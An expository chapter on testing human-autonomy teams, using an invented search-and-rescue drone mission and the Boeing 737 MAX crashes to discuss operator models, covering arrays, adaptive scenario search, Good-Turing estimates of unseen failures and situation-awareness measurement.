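People new to a machine often check its information against other sources, but Sparrow and colleagues write that people check less as their trust grows. Suppose search operators open the map before every approval in their first month. By the sixth month, they approve ordinary-looking requests based on the message alone. They now miss fewer deadlines but wrongly approve more of the unusual requests. A model built on the first month's data would overestimate how often they miss deadlines and underestimate how often they wrongly approve requests.

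The evidence for this kind of change is suggestive. Sparrow and colleagues discuss two crashes in which Teslas using the semi-autonomous Autopilot ran into stationary fire engines. The design relied on drivers to watch for such obstacles, and they suggest that drivers may grow overconfident with time. They wrote before the official investigations had finished, so this was only a possible explanation. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) also lists over-reliance on automation and the loss of skills that pilots no longer practise among the challenges for aviation.

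Adaptation can also improve performance. In the collision-avoidance simulations, pilots responded faster to the later prototype, which gave them an earlier warning and several instructions to practise on. The studies cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the practice, but the response times measured with the earlier prototype no longer described pilots using the later one.

Waiting to collect data until operators' habits settle would help, but this happens only after the team has been in service for some time, and a software update may unsettle those habits again. Some machines also keep learning in service. Haugh and colleagues point out that testers would then have to predict how the machine's learning will affect the team, as well as measure how the team performs today.

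Step 5 follows from the earlier ones. Suppose the engineers collect another 400 requests and their model predicts 398 of the answers. That is good evidence that it will predict the answers to similar requests. If they correct the model for the two misses, they need fresh data to check the correction, and those data will also come from particular people in particular situations. Repeating the process should make surprises rarer, which supports a claim about how often they happen but does not guarantee that none remain.

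### The dilemma between a free operator and a plausible one

The engineers can avoid listing the operator's reasons. The operator can only approve a request, refuse it or not answer, so the engineers could let the modelled operator do any of these at any time and have the model checker explore them all. The checker would quickly find the low-fuel departure that led to the crash, and the model would not need a variable for survivors.

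The engineers would then have to make the aircraft safe whatever the operator did. They could have the software calculate the fuel needed to get home from each point and keep the aircraft from flying too far to return. The proof would again hold for every answer the operator could give. But the operator would earn no credit, in engineers' terms, meaning that the safety argument would not rely on anything he or she did.

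If the engineers want to count on the operator, they have to restrict the model to plausible behaviour, such as refusing when fuel is low. The proof then depends on real operators behaving the same way, which nobody can guarantee. The table applies both choices to three dangers in the search mission.

| Danger | If the modelled operator may do anything | If the modelled operator follows a rule |
|---|---|---|
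| The aircraft runs out of fuel outside its area | The engineers can rule it out only by having the software limit the distance | They can rule it out without a limit in the software, if operators always refuse when fuel is low |
| The aircraft flies among the helicopters | They cannot rule it out, because the software has no data on the helicopters | They can rule it out, if operators always refuse departures to the east |
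| The team loses a raft because nobody approved the departure | They cannot rule it out, because the operator may never answer | They can rule it out, if operators always answer correctly and in time |

Letting the modelled operator do anything therefore works for some dangers but not others. It is least useful for showing that the mission will succeed, since such an operator could refuse every request. Even this operator can take only the actions included in the model, so the model would not cover one who leaves the console to a colleague or asks the ship to search the same place again.

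Analysts might choose an intermediate restriction, such as allowing the modelled operator up to two mistakes per mission or any delay of up to a minute. Each tighter restriction lets them give the operator more credit but adds an assumption about how real operators behave. Disabling the approval button when fuel is low would remove one such assumption, but it would also stop the operator from sending the aircraft to the survivor.

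The FAA's framework sorts automated tasks into four categories, two of which correspond roughly to the sides of the dilemma. For a "supervised" task, the pilot must watch the automation and be able to correct it or take over. For an "autonomous" task, the pilot has no means of doing the task, so the automation must behave appropriately in all possible operating conditions. A designer who assumes no help from the operator has to meet something close to the standard for autonomous tasks. This may be even harder than in the FAA's case, because an operator who can still give orders can give harmful ones.

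### Why intermediate levels depend on the answer

At a high level of autonomy, designers can do without safety credit for the operator's actions because they did not intend to rely on the operator. When a person flies an aircraft directly, the safety argument depends on that person, but designers can support it with pilot licensing and long experience of people doing the same job. At an intermediate level, designers need credit for particular operator interventions, but they have little experience to support it because the interventions are often rare and the machine may be new.

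An operator's ability to handle unexpected situations is also hard to model. The FAA observes that pilots traditionally manage situations the designer did not anticipate, including unforeseen failures. According to Haugh and colleagues, testers of military equipment have likewise relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety. In the search mission, a person takes part in the decision to leave the area because that person may have information the software lacks. A model in which the operator always refuses when fuel is low excludes good improvisations along with bad ones. Proofs based on that model therefore leave out much of the judgment the operator is there to provide.

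### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after their pilots did not respond to a malfunction as Boeing had assumed they would. The malfunction involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to raise the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high angle-of-attack reading from either of two sensors could activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but it acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

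MCAS followed a fixed rule, so it was automation rather than autonomy. But the division of control between software and pilots was intermediate, because the software decided when to push the nose down and the pilots had to override it when it was wrong.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it with ordinary control movements. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately trim away the remaining force on the control column, and would follow a memorised procedure if the problem continued. These assumptions amount to an operator model written in words. They were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing told the NTSB that it used them for flight controls on all its aircraft.

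Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) investigated the first crash. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), whose findings AirInsight reproduces, found that Boeing expected crews to respond correctly within three seconds. Those crews did not know that MCAS existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time to an unwanted activation of MCAS, so it classed such an activation as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and set less demanding requirements for the system. The Indonesian report, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, found that the assumptions about crews, together with an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit, had made it seem acceptable for MCAS to rely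 on a single sensor.

Boeing tested the malfunction on pilots in a simulator. The testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt a heavier control column and noticed the nose dropping. But the testers did not simulate the false sensor reading behind the malfunction, so they left out the other warnings it would set off. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests included the largest stabiliser movement MCAS could command, whereas the Indonesian investigators found that the tests never included the full 2.5 degrees possible at low speed, or repeated activations.

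On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and heights. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. It later pushed the nose down again more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly countered the last few. All 189 people on board died. According to the Indonesian findings, the crew were reacting to the growing force on the column rather than to MCAS, which made their slower use of the trim switches understandable.

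A different crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same fault, on its previous flight. They countered several pushes before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced a larger false reading, 59 degrees above the correct sensor's. They discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Boeing had concluded that pilots could return the aircraft to level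 flight with the column alone or with the trim, but SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that this crew eventually could not oppose MCAS with either.

The three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Investigators have disagreed about how much the crews contributed to the accidents. The NTSB said its 2019 report did not analyse the pilots' actions, and it later complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). The case against Boeing's assumptions holds either way, because a safety assessment has to cover the responses crews actually make, including poor ones.

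The MAX crashes are limited evidence for the general argument, however, because Boeing already knew enough to simulate the false sensor reading and the warnings it triggered. A more careful model might therefore have exposed the problem. The crashes show what can happen when a design depends on an untested restriction on the operator, but they do not show that every restriction will fail.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, and manufacturers to reassess other airliners, wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond to a failure immediately and correctly. These reassessments were to consider every alert that might accompany the failure. The NTSB also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations concerned displays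 that would show pilots which action matters most when several alerts appear together.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. In December 2024 the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) published a method for predicting flight-crew errors, and in December 2025 it published guidance on choosing representative pilots for tests, according to GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*. Such methods improve the assumptions and should catch more mistakes like the one in Boeing's simulator tests, but the design still depends on those assumptions.

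### Assuming a worse operator

Engineers can make a model conservative by assuming an operator who is worse than most real ones. For example, if the search aircraft can safely circle for 60 seconds while it waits, a proof for a 60-second delay also guarantees safety for any shorter delay, provided that a slower answer is never safer than a quick one.

Decisions are harder to model conservatively, because it is often unclear which answer is worse. When fuel is low, approving a departure endangers the aircraft, but refusing it may abandon a survivor. A model that always gives the same answer is conservative about one danger and optimistic about the other. A generous time limit also does not cover operators who never understand the problem, like the nine pilots whose autopilot levelled off.

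### Narrowing the conditions of use

The designers could also limit the aircraft to conditions like those in their record of the operators' behaviour. They might allow departures only in daylight, with a reliable link and plenty of fuel. The software can enforce some of these limits, such as the one on fuel. Under these limits, that record is a better guide to what the operators will do.

But written limits cannot prevent unusual events, such as a ship reporting a survivor. The FAA notes that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside the limits their designers and operators planned for, and that pilots must then manage with whatever they have. Narrow limits also make the aircraft less useful, since people are more likely to need rescue in bad weather.

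### Training people to respond alike

Training can reduce the differences among operators, especially in responses they practise often. Haugh and colleagues argue that designers of autonomous systems should treat training as part of the design and validate it early. An operator model would then describe people with that training, a smaller and more predictable group than operators in general.

Training helps only the people who receive it, and only in the situations it includes. Cardosi and colleagues warn that pilots from different airlines may perform differently because of their companies' procedures and cultures, and that the FAA has no control over how foreign airlines train their crews. They also cite research in which pilots who spoke English as a second language took longer to respond to malfunctions because of the technical wording.

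Written instructions do not ensure uniform behaviour either. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive instructing 737 MAX pilots to move the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew apparently did so but then switched them back while struggling with the control column. Operators who behave uniformly can also all be wrong, as when the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust their system.

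### Claiming a probability instead of a guarantee

The requirement for the search mission allows up to one bad answer in 1,000, so a single unforeseen approval does not contradict it. The argument does not rule out a claim of this kind, which is that the model will miss some cases but only rarely. Engineers make the same sort of claim about hardware.

It is hard to find out how rare they are. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB thought that more rigorous methods for assessing pilots' responses to failures probably existed, but it worried that they were not common or required.

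A measured rate also applies only to the mix of situations it was measured in. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that statistical sampling can solve this problem for autonomous systems, because testers are unlikely to know how often each combination of conditions will occur in use. If operators refuse every low-fuel request during summer exercises, the record is little evidence of what they will do in winter searches, when ships report survivors more often.

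Developers can show that an event is unlikely without measuring its probability directly. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of weapons containing explosives, whose developers must show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below a threshold, typically one in a million. Nobody can run enough tests to measure such a rate, so the developers combine analysis with all other available evidence. A similar argument for the search team would need an estimate of how often operators meet situations that the model leaves out. The model cannot provide that estimate, so it has to come from evidence about the missions.

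## Choosing test scenarios and estimating what they leave out

To find out how often the search team will meet situations that its models leave out, testers have to fly or simulate missions and see what happens. They can try only a small share of the possible missions, and they can choose that share in five steps:

1. List the factors that might change how well the team performs, including the operator's own condition.
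2. Choose a few values for each factor.
3. Choose which combinations of values to test.
4. Search for trouble near the worst results.
5. Estimate how much trouble remains unseen.

Testers choose scenarios to increase coverage, the share of relevant conditions and scenarios about which they have some evidence. Software engineers also use "coverage" to mean the share of a program's code that runs during a test. The Department of Defense warns that high code coverage does not necessarily mean the whole system has been tested adequately.

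### Factors that belong to the operator

The department's guidebook lists many factors that can affect an autonomous system, including about ten for weather alone, from temperature to the angle of the sun. It also lists the number of teammates, their roles and how they communicate and cooperate, but not how busy, tired or experienced they are. A tester who worked only from this list could cover many weather conditions but run every mission with the same well-rested, expert operator.

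The table gives ten invented factors for the search mission, four of which describe the operator.

| Factor | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Weather | Clear; haze; a squall at one edge of the area; squalls across most of it |
| Object in view | Nothing; raft; debris; small boat |
| Object's drift | Staying inside the area; north; west; east, towards the helicopters |
| Fuel above the reserve | 40 minutes; 15 minutes; 5 minutes; none |
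| Link delay each way | None; 3 seconds; 6 seconds; 7 seconds |
| Fault that the screen does not show | None; camera; radar; fuel gauge |
| Operator's workload | No radio calls waiting; one; two; three |
| Operator's fatigue | First hour of a shift; fourth; eighth; eighth hour of a night shift |
| Operator's experience | First week; first month; sixth month; several years |
| Operator's belief about the aircraft | Correct; it always searches lanes in order; it never leaves without asking; its fuel gauge reads low |

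Earlier analysis supplies many of these values. For example, the link delays include six and seven seconds because Requirement 1 covers delays of up to six seconds. The hidden faults come from past accidents, such as the one involving a Tornado whose cockpit did not show that its identification equipment had failed.

Testers cannot control all ten factors in the same way. They can change the link delay between missions, but they have to recruit experienced operators and wait for people to become tired. They can influence an operator's beliefs only indirectly, for example by first running several missions in which the aircraft searches its lanes in order, so that the operator comes to believe it always does. The guidebook advises planners to allow for such limits on what they can control or randomise.

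Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At 30 minutes per mission, flying each combination once would take almost 60 years nonstop. The guidebook estimates that a real autonomous system has billions to trillions of combinations. Sparrow and colleagues argue that the number grows even faster when people and machines share the work, because timing and psychology add further possibilities. Simulators can run the machine's software through vast numbers of scenarios faster than real time, but scenarios with a human operator must run in real time.

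### When a designed experiment works

Design of experiments is a branch of statistics for choosing a small number of test points from which analysts can infer performance between those points. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a new car tyre. Engineers couldn't test it on every combination of surface, temperature, moisture and curve, but they know from physics which factors matter and how they interact, so a few well-chosen tests are enough.

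According to Tate and Sparrow, the approach copes with a very large number of combinations only under four conditions:

- Testers know which factors are important.
- There are not too many important factors.
- Performance changes smoothly between test points.
- Testers know in advance where small changes in the factors are likely to cause rapid changes in performance.

They expect that autonomous systems will generally not meet all four conditions. A human-autonomy team makes the first condition harder to meet because operators act on reasons that nobody has listed, such as news of a survivor. It also makes the second harder to meet because the operator's factors are added to the machine's.

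The last two conditions can fail when people change their strategy. Suppose search operators answer a request after 8 seconds with no radio calls waiting, 11 seconds with one and 14 seconds with two. A straight line through these points predicts 17 seconds with three calls, within the 20-second limit. But with three calls waiting, operators deal with all of them before looking at the screen again, and answer the request after 50 seconds. The jump might come at two calls for a new operator and at four for an experienced one, so testers cannot know in advance where it will occur. They do know where the software's timer will cause a jump, because the designers set the timer.

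Designed experiments are still the best choice for narrow questions. A comparison of two screen designs at three levels of workload has only six conditions, and testers can assign operators to them at random. The guidebook recommends running such experiments in sequence, using the results of each to plan the next. For example, if the first experiment includes three waiting calls, testers can use the next to examine the range from two to four more closely.

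### Covering every pair and triple

Testers who can't infer what happens between test points can still use a covering array to make sure that every combination of values for a small number of factors occurs in at least one test. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes a covering array as a table with one row per test and one column per factor. In an array of strength 2, every possible pair of values from any two columns appears in at least one row. In an array of strength 3, the same is true of every triple of values from any three columns.

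Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors. Each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations. A single mission sets all ten factors and therefore covers 45 of these combinations, so testers need at least 720 ÷ 45 = 16 missions to cover them all. Covering every combination of values for three factors takes at least 64 missions, because there are 120 × 64 = 7,680 such combinations and each mission covers 120.

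With ten factors, however, no array is that small, because some combinations must occur more than once. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists the smallest possible sizes, or a range where the exact size was unknown. Sixteen missions can cover all pairs for at most five four-value factors, and 64 can cover all triples for at most six. For ten factors, the paper gives a range of 19 to 24 missions to cover all pairs. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) reports that seven four-value factors need 21 missions, which narrows the range for ten to between 21 and 24.

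| What the missions cover | Number of combinations | Minimum by division | Smallest possible number of missions | Hours of flying, at the upper figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 720 | 16 | 21 to 24 | 12 |
| All triples | 7,680 | 64 | 76 to 112 | 56 |
| All sets of four values | 53,760 | 256 | 304 to 508 | 254 |
| All sets of five | 258,048 | 1,024 | 1,216 to 2,044 | 1,022 |
| All sets of six | 860,160 | 4,096 | 4,864 to 11,197 | 5,599 |
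| Everything | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 |

The ranges date from 2010, except for the tighter figure for pairs, and mathematicians may have found smaller arrays since. Charles Colbourn maintained the standard online tables of the best known sizes for many years. Grömping reports that the tables ended in 2025, after Colbourn retired and his university redesigned its website, though copies survive.

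If testers instead chose 24 missions at random, they would cover only about 79 per cent of the pairs on average and leave about 150 untested.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends testing combinations of factors much larger than pairs. Its web page *Autonomous Systems*, updated in June 2026, cites research showing that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors, and concludes that testing all combinations of five to seven factors can give high assurance. For the search mission, covering all sets of six would take at least 2,432 hours, which is practical in simulation but not with people. Much of the research behind the six-factor finding examined software faults, and it is not known whether teams that include people fail in the same way.

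One of NIST's examples is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, which it describes as the result of a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. All four concern what the car had to detect. The National Transportation Safety Board also blamed the driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. Testers could cover every combination of NIST's four factors without testing how the system performs with an inattentive driver.

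Testers can also use NIST's software to see which combinations a finished set of tests covered and which it missed. This is useful for trials with people, which seldom go exactly to plan. If a tired operator goes home early or the weather changes, testers can recalculate the coverage and add a mission to test the missing pairs.

Some missing pairs will be impossible. For instance, an object cannot drift east if there is no object. Testers should remove such pairs from the list before they calculate coverage, and record why, so that no one later mistakes an untested pair for an impossible one.

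### Order, timing and repetition

A covering array shows which conditions occur together but not in what order. The fault that model checking found in the search mission occurred only when the operator approved a departure, then took the camera, and ten seconds passed. If the operator had taken the camera before approving the departure, the mission might have gone well. The Department of Defense treats differences in timing as effectively different inputs to the system.

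Testers can also cover the order of events systematically. Suppose five events can happen in any of 120 orders: a squall appears, a ship calls, an object nears the boundary, the link slows down and the coastguard asks for an update. Two missions are enough to put each event before and after every other one, if the second mission reverses the order of the first. Covering every possible order of every set of three events takes at least six missions, because there are 60 such orders and each mission contains ten.

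The time between events also matters. An operator may still be on the radio if a call began 2 seconds before a request, but not if it began 40 seconds before. Testers can add this time as an eleventh factor with four values, which raises the number of combinations to more than four million.

A covering array also requires only one run of each combination. Software that follows fixed rules normally responds the same way under identical conditions, but a person may not. One correct answer with two calls waiting and a six-second delay shows that an operator can succeed under those conditions, but estimating how often operators succeed takes many more trials.

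### Searching for the edge

In an adaptive search, each result helps determine the next test. Suppose a simulated team succeeds when the link has no delay and fails when the delay is 12 seconds each way. The search tries 6 seconds, then 3 or 9 depending on the result, and keeps halving the gap. Seven runs locate the limit to within a tenth of a second, whereas testing every tenth of a second would take 121 runs.

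With ten factors, the limit is no longer a single number, because the delay a team can tolerate depends on the other nine factors. Search tools therefore often fit a statistical model to the results so far and choose the next test where the model predicts a sharp change in performance or where its predictions are least certain. In 2018 Tate and Sparrow wrote that several tools of this kind were in development but none was yet standard. The 2025 guidebook recommends the approach and names three tools but does not report how well they work.

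Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) applied adaptive search to a camera-based control system from the car industry, in a study that NIST summarises. Their evolutionary search kept the most dangerous scenarios from each round, then varied and recombined them to make the next. They steered the search with decision trees, which learn simple rules that separate dangerous scenarios from safe ones. The combined method found 78 per cent more distinct critical scenarios than a baseline evolutionary search, and identified the conditions likely to cause failures. This figure compares two search methods, so it does not show how many dangerous scenarios both missed.

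A search can also keep finding the same kind of failure. Klück and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of testing automated driving. Tests that covered every three-way combination of parameter values found every type of fault on the study's list, while search-based and random tests did not do so in every experiment. It therefore makes sense to start with a covering array and then search near the tests that gave the worst results.

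Some searches look for sequences of events. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) built one that looked for the most likely series of events leading to a near collision between aircraft, even with a prototype collision-avoidance system in use. It found more near collisions than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more likely. Including likelihood is useful because a search that ignores it may spend its time on accidents that would require many improbable events in a row.

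All of these searches need many simulated runs, so a search that includes the operator has to use an operator model, and any such model is incomplete. Most of the driving studies on NIST's page vary factors such as the road, weather, other vehicles and pedestrians, and none of the summaries mentions a supervising driver's workload or beliefs. Realistic driver models, which the BERTHA project is trying to build, could help fill this gap.

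To combine simulation with people, the guidebook suggests that testers first run large batches of cheap simulations and discard the conditions in which the system obviously succeeds or fails, since further tests would teach them little. They then run expensive, realistic tests in the remaining conditions. If the results differ from the simulation, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation, so they correct it and run the batches again.

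Running the halving search directly on people would be risky. A single lucky answer at 6 seconds would send the search towards 9 and away from the true limit, so testers would have to repeat each point several times. Operators also learn during the search, so by the time it nears the limit, they will have practised the hardest cases far more than operators in service would.

### Estimating what remains unseen

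Tate and Sparrow argue that developers of complex autonomous systems will have to show that catastrophic risks nobody has identified are extremely rare. It may seem impossible to measure something nobody has seen, but the things that testers have seen only once provide a clue. Alan Turing had the idea during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If *n* is the number of trials and *f*₁ is the number of kinds of event that occurred exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

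chance that the next trial shows a new kind ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*.

Suppose the search team flies 200 trial missions, each with at most one breakdown, and 12 kinds of breakdown occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next mission will show a new kind of breakdown is 12 ÷ 200, or 6 per cent. The estimate comes from treating each mission in turn as the next one and comparing it with the other 199. In 12 of the 200 cases, the mission shows a kind of breakdown that appears in none of the others.

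The estimate is rough. If five more kinds of breakdown occurred exactly twice, a formula from Esty (1983) gives a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 10.5 per cent. Even so, 6 per cent is high for this team, because the requirement allows one bad answer in 500 missions. At that rate, new kinds of breakdown would reach the limit by themselves if one in 30 of these breakdowns led to a bad answer.

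The estimate also depends on how the testers define a kind of breakdown. If they group the 12 single breakdowns into four broader kinds with three cases each, *f*₁ falls to zero, and so does the estimate. They should therefore fix their categories before the trials. Even then, an estimate of zero would mean only that new kinds had become too rare for 200 trials to reveal.

The method assumes that testers draw their trials independently, from the same mix of conditions as real missions. A covering array breaks this assumption because it uses each value about equally often, however rare it is in service. A directed search breaks it more severely and can make the estimate too high or too low. A search that moves from one trouble spot to the next will find new kinds of breakdown more often than real missions would, while one that stays around a single trouble spot will soon stop finding new kinds,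 even though other conditions remain unexplored. Testers should therefore draw a separate set of missions independently from the real mix of conditions, and calculate the estimate from those alone.

Trials with people can violate the assumption of independence even under realistic conditions. If ten operators fly 20 missions each, the 200 missions reflect the habits of only ten people. With an eleventh operator, the team may break down in new ways that the estimate does not account for.

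Testers who have deliberately flown too many missions of one type can correct for it if they know how common that type is in service. Suppose 100 of the 200 missions had squalls and produced 10 of the 12 single breakdowns, and the other 100 produced two. The estimated chance of a new kind of breakdown is then 10 per cent with squalls and 2 per cent without. If one real mission in ten has a squall, the overall chance is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 per cent, less than half the original 6 per cent. Testers will seldom know such proportions, so they should also report how the answer changes with them. If three missions in ten have squalls, the chance rises to 4.4 per cent.

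## Running trials with real operators

Testers can estimate unseen breakdowns and settle the questions that operator models leave open only by running missions with real operators. They have to choose who takes part, how realistic the setting is, what to measure and how many missions to run. These choices affect one another. For example, a more realistic setting usually means fewer operators and fewer answers. The number of operators matters even when the number of answers is the same, because 3,000 answers from 50 operators are much weaker evidence than 3,000 from 3,000 operators.

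### Who takes part

Participants should resemble the people who will do the job and should have the same training. The engineers who designed the search aircraft's screen would make poor participants because they know that the lane counter does not show which lanes are complete, and a newly trained operator may not know this.

Recruitment can also distort comparisons between studies. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from an automated car. Studies with more realistic simulators tended to have older participants, probably because universities test students in simple simulators while companies test middle-aged drivers in elaborate ones. An apparent effect of the simulator may therefore be due to differences between the participants.

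Participants' responses also change during a trial. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. In service, an operator may meet a particular surprise only once, so testers should report first responses separately. Each participant can give only one first response to a given surprise, which is a reason to recruit more participants instead of flying more missions with the same ones.

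The Department of Defense advises testers to check that the team's performance holds up when operators are stressed, busy or tired. For the search mission, some participants should therefore work the eighth hour of a night shift.

### How realistic the setting is

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose evaluating AI systems in three tiers. The first tests the machine alone, which is fast and cheap. The second uses stand-ins for people, such as simulated users, so that designers can compare many versions. The third uses real participants, which they reserve mainly for systems close to deployment. They warn that simulated users based on language models probably under-represent fatigue, emotion, bias and the variety of real people. They do not test the three-tier approach in the paper.

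If operators join only at the end of testing, the design may be hard to change by then. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the operator's interface early, while the results can still influence the design. A project can follow both proposals by having a few operators try an early mock-up and many take part in the final trial.

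Hobbs and colleagues increase realism in steps, starting with a simple simulation and then a detailed one. Next they run the software on the spacecraft's own processor, connected to the simulation, then add real sensors and actuators. Robots that imitate the spacecraft's motion can follow, and the last step is flight. At every step they want closed-loop tests, in which each decision changes the simulated spacecraft's state and therefore the software's next inputs. Traditional tests often replay recorded data, so a bad decision doesn't affect what follows.

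They applied these steps, apart from the robots, to a neural network that kept a small satellite's sensor on target while avoiding the Sun. Before the flight, they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the processor and eight with the hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in the pointing commands and showed that they came too often for the satellite to settle between them. The ground results closely matched those in orbit. But the case study reports no trial with operators, so this match is not evidence that simulators predict what people will do.

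Operators also need closed-loop tests, in which their decisions affect what happens next. Testers could replay recorded missions and ask operators whether they would approve each departure, which would show whether the requests are clear. But an operator who wrongly approved one would never have to find the aircraft again or explain its absence to the coastguard, because the next recorded request would arrive regardless of the operator's answer.

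| Setting | In the search mission | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | The operator answers requests on an ordinary computer | Whether people understand the messages and buttons | Radio traffic, link delay and fatigue |
| Simulator | A full console with radio calls, and the real software flying a simulated aircraft | Judgement under workload, including dangerous cases | Faults in the real link and sensors, and real danger |
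| Mixed live and simulated | A real aircraft flies while a computer adds rafts, ships and helicopters to its data | Real delays and manoeuvres in safe versions of dangerous cases | Real rafts in real waves |
| Flight | Real aircraft, real objects and operators on shift | Whether the earlier settings predicted what happens in service | Rare events in useful numbers |

The YFQ-44A's shot at a digital target in July 2026 was a mixed test of this kind.

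The department also recommends different tests for different operator roles. When the operator is in the loop, testers should focus on whether the screen supports an informed decision. When the operator is on the loop, they should check whether the machine detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the operator responds well. The search mission needs both kinds of test, so some trial missions should include a poor route inside the area, which the operator ought to stop even though the aircraft has not requested approval.

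### Measuring shared mission understanding

A mission can go well while the operator misunderstands what the aircraft is doing, so testers have to check what the operator believes during the mission, before the outcome is known. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in the late 1980s. Testers freeze the simulation at unpredictable times, so that operators cannot prepare, and blank the screens. The operator then answers questions about what is present, what it means and what will happen next, and testers score the answers against the simulator's record.

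SAGAT has two main drawbacks. Testers cannot freeze a real aircraft, and the questions test memory. An operator who knows exactly where to find the fuel reading may not remember it once the screen is blank.

Francis Durso and colleagues developed an alternative in the 1990s, the Situation Present Assessment Method, which leaves the screens on and the task running. The operator signals readiness for a question, and testers time the answer. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator either knew the fact or knew where to look. In a flight trial, the question could arrive as a radio call from the coastguard. However, a question adds work and can correct the misunderstanding it is meant to measure. An operator who has to say which lanes remain may notice that the screen does not show them. In a 2021 review, Endsley found that SAGAT detected differences in awareness more consistently than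 Durso's method did, though she developed SAGAT herself.

The following example scores one freeze by hand, using the earlier mission in which the aircraft postponed lanes 4 to 6 because of a squall. Testers freeze the simulation at minute 21, when the request to leave the area appears. They have decided in advance to accept any fuel estimate within three minutes of the true figure.

| Question | Truth | Aircraft's data | Operator's answer | Operator correct? | Operator and aircraft agree? |
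|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which lanes has the aircraft searched? | 1 to 3 and 7 to 10 | 1 to 3 and 7 to 10 | 1 to 7 | No | No |
| Where is the squall? | Over lanes 4 to 6 | Over lanes 4 to 6 | There is no squall | No | No |
| What is the drifting object? | Debris | Raft | Raft | No | Yes |
| How much fuel is left above the reserve? | 14 minutes | 14 minutes | 12 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| What will the aircraft do if you do not answer? | Stay inside | Stay inside | Stay inside | Yes | Yes |
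| Where will it go if you refuse? | Lane 4 | Lane 4 | Home | No | No |

The operator is correct on two of the six questions, and the aircraft's data is correct on five. They agree on three, but both are wrong about the object in one of those, so both are correct on only two. Testers who measured only agreement would have given the team credit for the shared mistake.

Averages also don't show which answers matter to a decision. Here, a wrong fuel estimate would have made little difference, but the wrong belief about the lanes could leave three of them unsearched. Before the trial, testers should list the facts each decision depends on. They can then count a decision as unsupported if the operator has any of those facts wrong, even if the decision turns out well.

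Testers can ask operators for many more predictions like the one in the last question in the table. Suppose they freeze the simulation 100 times to ask what the aircraft will do next, and it carries on as before in 90 cases and changes its plan in ten. An operator who always predicts that it will carry on scores 90 per cent but misses every change, so testers should score the predictions for those ten cases separately. They should also compare the software's predictions of the operator's next action with what the operator does. If the software makes no explicit prediction, they can examine the assumptions built into it, such as that the operator will answer within 20 seconds.

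Testers get the machine's side of these comparisons from its logs. The search aircraft's logs should record the goal, map, route, identified contacts, permissions and open requests, each with a timestamp. Testers also need to know when each message reached the operator's screen, because otherwise a six-second link delay could look like a disagreement between the operator and the aircraft.

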